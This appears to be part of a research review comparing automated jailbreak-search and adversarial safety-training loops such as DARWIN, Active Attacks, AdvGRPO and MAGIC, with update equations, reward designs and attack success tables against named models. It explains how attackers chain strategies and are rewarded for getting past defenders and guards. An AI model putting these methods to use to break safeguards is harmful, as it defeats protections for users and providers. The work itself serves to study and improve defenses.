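DARWIN stores its attack knowledge in a list of strategies instead of in the attacker's weights. The list grows from 50 strategies to 200. New ones come from public sources, from combining and altering existing strategies, and from revising ones that failed. DARWIN adds a strategy only if it differs enough from the existing ones and succeeds more than 80% of the time against a small test model. The success requirement could exclude a strategy that works mainly on hardened models.

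For each goal, the attacker applies one strategy. If the attempt fails, it adds a second strategy to the same prompt, then a third, and then starts again. It can try 20 of these chains, for a limit of 60 queries. In beam search terms, this is a width of 1, a depth of 3 and 20 restarts.

DARWIN doesn't rank candidates for the same goal. It learns which strategy to try after which. T(i, j) is its preference for strategy j after strategy i has failed, and it updates that preference after each attempt:

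T(i, j) ← T(i, j) + α [r + γ max T(j, k) − T(i, j)]

The reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The maximum covers every strategy k that could follow j, so j also gets some credit for leading to useful next steps. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, and rescale the preferences after each update to sum to 1.

With 200 strategies, each strategy's preference starts at 0.5%. One success raises it to about 9.5%, while one failure lowers it only to 0.475%. The preferences carry over to the next goal, so the attacker learns quickly, but it could come to depend on a pair of strategies that succeeded early by luck.

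Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system, starting each version from the same 50 strategies. These are the success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full DARWIN | 78.2% |
| Without learned strategy selection | 65.0% |
| Without reflection on failures | 59.0% |
| Without combining and altering strategies | 56.5% |
| Without new strategies from outside | 52.0% |

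Cutting off outside sources caused the biggest loss. This is relevant to Wang and colleagues' loop, which learned from ten papers at the start and then depended on what its attacker could generate on its own.

### Does a wider search produce a better defense?

DARWIN trains a guard, a separate classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe before they reach the model. Its results may not carry over to a defender that writes its own refusals. But Qi and colleagues test unfamiliar attacks more carefully than most. They excluded whole types of attack from the search and training, then applied 30 strategies of those types to 100 new goals.

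| Guard | Success rate of excluded attack types |
|---|---|
| DARWIN's guard at the 50-strategy stage | 54% |
| Final guard, trained with the same 50 strategies throughout | 49% |
| Final guard, trained with a growing list that ignored the current guard | 38% |
| Final guard, trained with a growing list and feedback from the current guard | 26% |

Training longer on the same strategies hardly helped. New strategies helped more, and aiming them at the guard's current weaknesses helped further. The excluded attacks were a fixed set of prompts, so a determined attacker who adapts to the guard would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

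The guard also trains on harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks, so it can't do well by rejecting every disguised request. Without these examples, it allowed 59% of requests, down from 80%, on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also caught more attacks, so it would have looked better if judged by attack success alone.

### A direct comparison with Lifelong Safety Alignment

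Qi and colleagues also tested Wang and colleagues' attacker on four models from the first half of 2026. These are the results on HarmBench goals:

| Attack | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 52.7% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 1.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' attacker | 79.0% | 58.5% | 72.7% | 21.2% |
| MAGIC's attacker | 81.2% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 36.2% |
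| DARWIN | 99.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 78.2% |

Every attack had 60 queries per goal and the same judge, GPT-4o. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the top rating of 5. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same answers, the success rates for Wang and colleagues' attacker changed by at most two percentage points.

The methods differed in both attacker model and preparation. DARWIN's attacker has 7 billion parameters and Wang and colleagues' has 32 billion, so model size can't explain DARWIN's lead. But DARWIN started with 200 tested strategies, and the 60 queries don't include the work of finding them. Qi and colleagues also ran the other methods with default settings, which may not be the best for this budget.

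The success rates overstate how much usable harmful content the attacks obtained. Qi and colleagues also scored each final answer with StrongREJECT's measure of how specific and convincing it was. When DARWIN attacked GPT-5.5, the average score over all goals was 0.53 out of 1, so the answers counted as successes averaged at most 0.57.

Most importantly for overfitting, DARWIN was tested on the hardened models released from earlier loops. It broke Wang and colleagues' defender on 92% of goals, with an average of 21 queries, and three defenders trained with MAGIC on 97% to 100% of goals.

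With eight prompts per goal, Wang and colleagues' own attacker had broken their final defender on only 7% of goals. The larger budget alone doesn't explain the gap. Even if every prompt had the same independent chance of success, going from eight prompts to 60 would raise the success rate from 7% to only about 42%.

This is stronger evidence of a gap than the disputed Simple Adaptive Attack result, but the goals and judge differ from those in Wang and colleagues' test, and Qi and colleagues report no result for RR, the model this defender started from. If DARWIN breaks RR on nearly every goal within a few queries, the training may have helped considerably, since MAGIC's Qwen2.5-7B defender lasted an average of only 2.8 queries.

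### Hardening the defender to move the attacker

An attacker can stay in a narrow range of attacks even with a good search, because repeating an easy success earns more reward than looking for a hard one. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) changes the defender during the attacker's training so that the easy successes stop earning reward.

Their attacker learns by reinforcement learning with a GFlowNet objective, which trains a model to produce many good outputs in proportion to their value instead of only the best one. The ideal attacker would write prompt x with this probability:

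p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p_ref is the probability under the original attacker, r is the average probability that the judge assigns to the answer being harmful, and β controls how much success matters. A lower β concentrates the attacker on the prompts with the highest reward.

Suppose the original attacker is equally likely to write three kinds of prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and β is 0.1. Suppose also that refusal training lowers the reward of any kind it covers to 0.05. The ideal shares would change as follows:

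| Kind of prompt | At first | After training against A | After training against A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| B | 4.7% | 72.9% | 1.1% |
| C | 1.7% | 26.8% | 97.8% |

A has become worse at breaking the defender, so B and C take over even though they have not improved. The attacker therefore works through the defender's weaknesses roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

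A real attacker may not follow this ideal, because after long training on A it may write B too rarely to learn that B now earns a higher reward. Each time Yun and colleagues harden the defender, they therefore reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its replay buffer. They store the successful prompts from every period separately and train the final defender on all of them.

Wang and colleagues' loop also hardens the defender, but it starts the second round with an attacker trained on the first round's successes. A fresh attacker might have explored more, though it would also have lacked any general skill the old one had gained. The main comparison in *Active Attacks* adds defender hardening and attacker resetting together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

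With the same number of reward queries, GFlowNet training with these changes produced defenders that resisted an average of 99.7% of the test attacks across four small models, compared with 91.0% without the changes. The added fine-tuning increased training time by only 6%. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the ordinary GFlowNet defender, while the ordinary attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the new defender.

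Yun and colleagues divide these two numbers and call the result a gain of more than 400 times. This ratio is a poor measure of robustness, since it is large mainly because the denominator is tiny. The 31% is more informative because it shows that ordinary training had left a large gap that a similar attacker could find.

The collected prompts were also useful for training other models. After Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on prompts found against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it resisted 99.3% of the test attacks, compared with 70.5% after training on the ordinary GFlowNet prompts.

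All these test attacks came from the methods being compared, most of which use the same attacker base model and the same judge, Llama Guard 2. None of these methods resembles TAP or a gradient-guided suffix search. The results are good evidence that the method covers more of what this kind of attacker can write, but much weaker evidence about other attackers.

### Group-normalized rewards in AdvGRPO

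The loops in this group train both models by reinforcement learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* introduces AdvGRPO, which compares several attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. GPT-4.1 scores each attempt from 0 to 1. The attacker has two main rewards:

- The attack reward measures how well the defender's answer fulfills the goal. The answer must be on topic and either harmful or detailed.
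- The prompt reward measures whether the attack keeps to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense. It is 0 if the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself.

For each reward, AdvGRPO subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (r − μ) / σ

It then adds the normalized rewards, using a weight for each, and rescales the totals across the whole training batch. Here is an invented group of four attacks with equal weights, before the final rescaling:

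| Attack | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Normalized attack reward | Normalized prompt reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.76 | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −1.76 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.15 | +1.00 | +0.85 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.68 | −1.00 | +0.68 |

Training makes attacks 1, 3 and 4 more likely and attack 2 less likely. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, this method learns from failed attacks and distinguishes near misses from clear failures.

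Normalizing each reward separately keeps a reward with little variation from having almost no effect on the sum. But it can also give small differences too much weight. In the example, a difference of 0.1 in prompt quality outweighs a much larger difference in attack success, so attack 3 ends up ahead of attack 4. Giving the attack reward twice the weight would put attack 4 well ahead.

The defender's reward on a harmful goal is 1 minus the attack reward. On harmless requests, a separate reward measures whether the defender's answer is relevant and detailed, so refusing everything scores badly. Limiting the size of each update and penalizing movement far from the original model keep the updates stable.

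If every attack on a goal gets the same score, the normalized reward is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from those attacks. This would happen often if an untrained attacker faced a strong defender. AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone first, then alternates between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate averaged 32.1% over three runs without the first stage, compared with 21.8% with it. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the results without the first stage varied widely between runs.

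### How the other loops differ

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame uses two models and trains them on preference pairs collected as they interact. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, AdvGame's developers chose preference training because they found the group-based method unstable, but AdvGRPO's own runs were stable.

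MAGIC uses two models and the same group-based method as AdvGRPO, but prepares its attacker with worked examples of 20 rewriting styles. Its attacker also rewrites harmless requests and earns a reward when the defender wrongly refuses them, so the loop searches for over-refusal as well as successful attacks. AdvGRPO gives its defender harmless requests without rewriting them.

Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training in three of the loops. The first four columns of numbers give attack success rates on fixed sets of prompts, and the last gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the defender answered.

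| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused nearly a fifth of the safe prompts. AdvGRPO mostly avoided these refusals but remained weak against DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that this weakness arose because the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings during training. Two methods that preserve variety among tokens did not solve this. With one of them, the choice of tokens stayed varied but the dominant strategy did not change.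 The paper proposes rewarding new strategies directly, but doesn't test this.

The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from AdvGame's paper, so the loops share a base defender but were not compared in a single controlled experiment. MAGIC's results on the same collections aren't comparable at all, because Wen and colleagues used a different judge, the same one that supplied MAGIC's training rewards. They measured 70.1% for the untrained model on WildJailbreak, almost 16 points below the figure in the table.

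Their test with rerun searches is more useful, because it used GPT-4o as a separate judge and attacks from outside the loop:

| Attack | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

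MAGIC's defender did better against every search, so it did not simply overfit to its own attacker. But the success rate of plain requests fell by 48%, compared with 43% for PAIR and 44% for TAP. Most of the protection against these searches could therefore come from refusing harmful requests more often in general. TAP's advantage over plain requests did not shrink, since it succeeded 2.5 times as often before training and 2.7 times as often afterwards. Protection was weaker still in a test of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, whose success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

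### Do alternating loops leave the attacker with obsolete exploits?

*Chasing Moving Targets* argues that when developers train the attacker and defender in separate stages, the attacker overfits to exploits that no longer work and the defender keeps falling behind. It proposes updating both continuously.

Wang and colleagues' results fit the first half of this, since their attacker recovered only slightly once the defender had trained on its successful attacks. But an exploit that no longer works against one defender may still work against another. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the attacker from this slow, alternating loop broke GPT-5.5 on more than half of the goals.

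The evidence for the remedy is weaker. AdvGRPO provides the closest test of the schedule, and switching between the models after every step instead of every ten did not help. The average attack success rate was 6.0% when switching every step and 4.9% when switching every ten on HarmBench, and 28.2% and 22.9% on DAN. These differences are small enough to be chance. But ten steps is still a short interval, so the result doesn't rule out harm from the much longer stages in Wang and colleagues' loop.

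MAGIC also uses an alternating schedule, and it beat Self-RedTeam against all five searches in Wen and colleagues' test. This result doesn't isolate the schedule's effect either, because MAGIC uses separate models and a better-prepared attacker. Wen and colleagues argue that training one model for opposite aims makes the updates conflict.

Their experiment with a frozen attacker is more surprising:

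| Version of MAGIC | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, only plain harmful requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker that keeps learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender that faced an outdated attacker resisted more attacks but became worse at answering harmless requests. The problem is even clearer in the version without an attacker, which answered nearly all the plain safe prompts but refused half of the disguised ones. An attacker that keeps learning seems to have helped this defender tell harmful goals from suspicious wording. It is unclear whether it also reduced overfitting to the search, because this table doesn't include PAIR, TAP or any other search rerun against each version.

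DARWIN gives better evidence for keeping the attacker up to date. In its guard experiment, feedback from the current guard lowered the success rate of excluded attack types from 38% to 26%. DARWIN alternates between attack and defense, so an alternating loop can avoid obsolete attacks if the search uses feedback from the latest defender and keeps receiving new strategies.

*Chasing Moving Targets* and *MAGIC* also offer theoretical guarantees that the defender will be safe if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior. The guarantees hold only if the attacker would exploit any remaining weakness, and one that has settled on a few strategies may not. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally infeasible for large language models.

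### An evaluation that would expose overfitting

A good evaluation would hold out search methods as well as goals. Before training, the developer could reserve a token-level search such as BEAST, a beam search over prompts such as TAP, and a strategy library such as DARWIN's, and keep their prompts out of the training data. After training, each search would run from scratch against both the original and the final defender.

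The developer would then compare how far each search's success rate had fallen, as in the Gemini tests. The comparison should also include plain harmful requests, because MAGIC's results show how much of an apparent gain can come from the model refusing those requests more often.

The developer would also train two attackers against the final defender, one starting from the loop's last attacker and the other from a different base model with different strategies. Both would train until their success rates levelled off, because a slow-learning attacker could make the defender look strong if training stopped after a fixed number of steps. If only the new attacker does well, the loop's attacker had probably run out of new attacks while the defender still had weaknesses.

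Every attack would need results at several budgets, such as 8, 60 and 340 queries per goal. Wang and colleagues tested with 8, Qi and colleagues tested with 60, and a full run of TAP uses at most 340. If an attack's curve is still rising at 340, the attack has not reached its limit.

A judge not used in training would label the answers, and people would check a sample of the flagged answers for each combination of defender and attack. Applying the same disguises to harmless requests would show whether the defender had learned to reject the disguise itself. DARWIN and MAGIC already generate such requests for training, so a developer could set some aside for testing.

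To tell whether the search helped, the developer would need control defenders trained on the same number of prompts. One could train on a fixed collection of attacks, and another on attacks from best-of-N sampling with the same query budget as the search. If the controls did as well on the held-out searches as the defender trained with beam search, the beam would have added overhead but no protection.

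A comparison of defenders needs enough goals to detect the difference that matters. With about 200 goals per defender, a fall from 20% to 10% would be detected four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 9% to 7%, the change in Wang and colleagues' second round, would take about 2,900 goals per defender if each faced different goals. It would take somewhat fewer if both faced the same ones.

With 200 goals, three held-out searches, four defenders and 60 queries per goal, the basic comparison would take at most 144,000 defender queries. That is close to the upper estimate of 160,000 for one of Wang and colleagues' search rounds. Allowing 340 queries per goal for every pairing of search and defender would raise the maximum to 816,000, so a developer might use the larger budget only for the original and final defenders.
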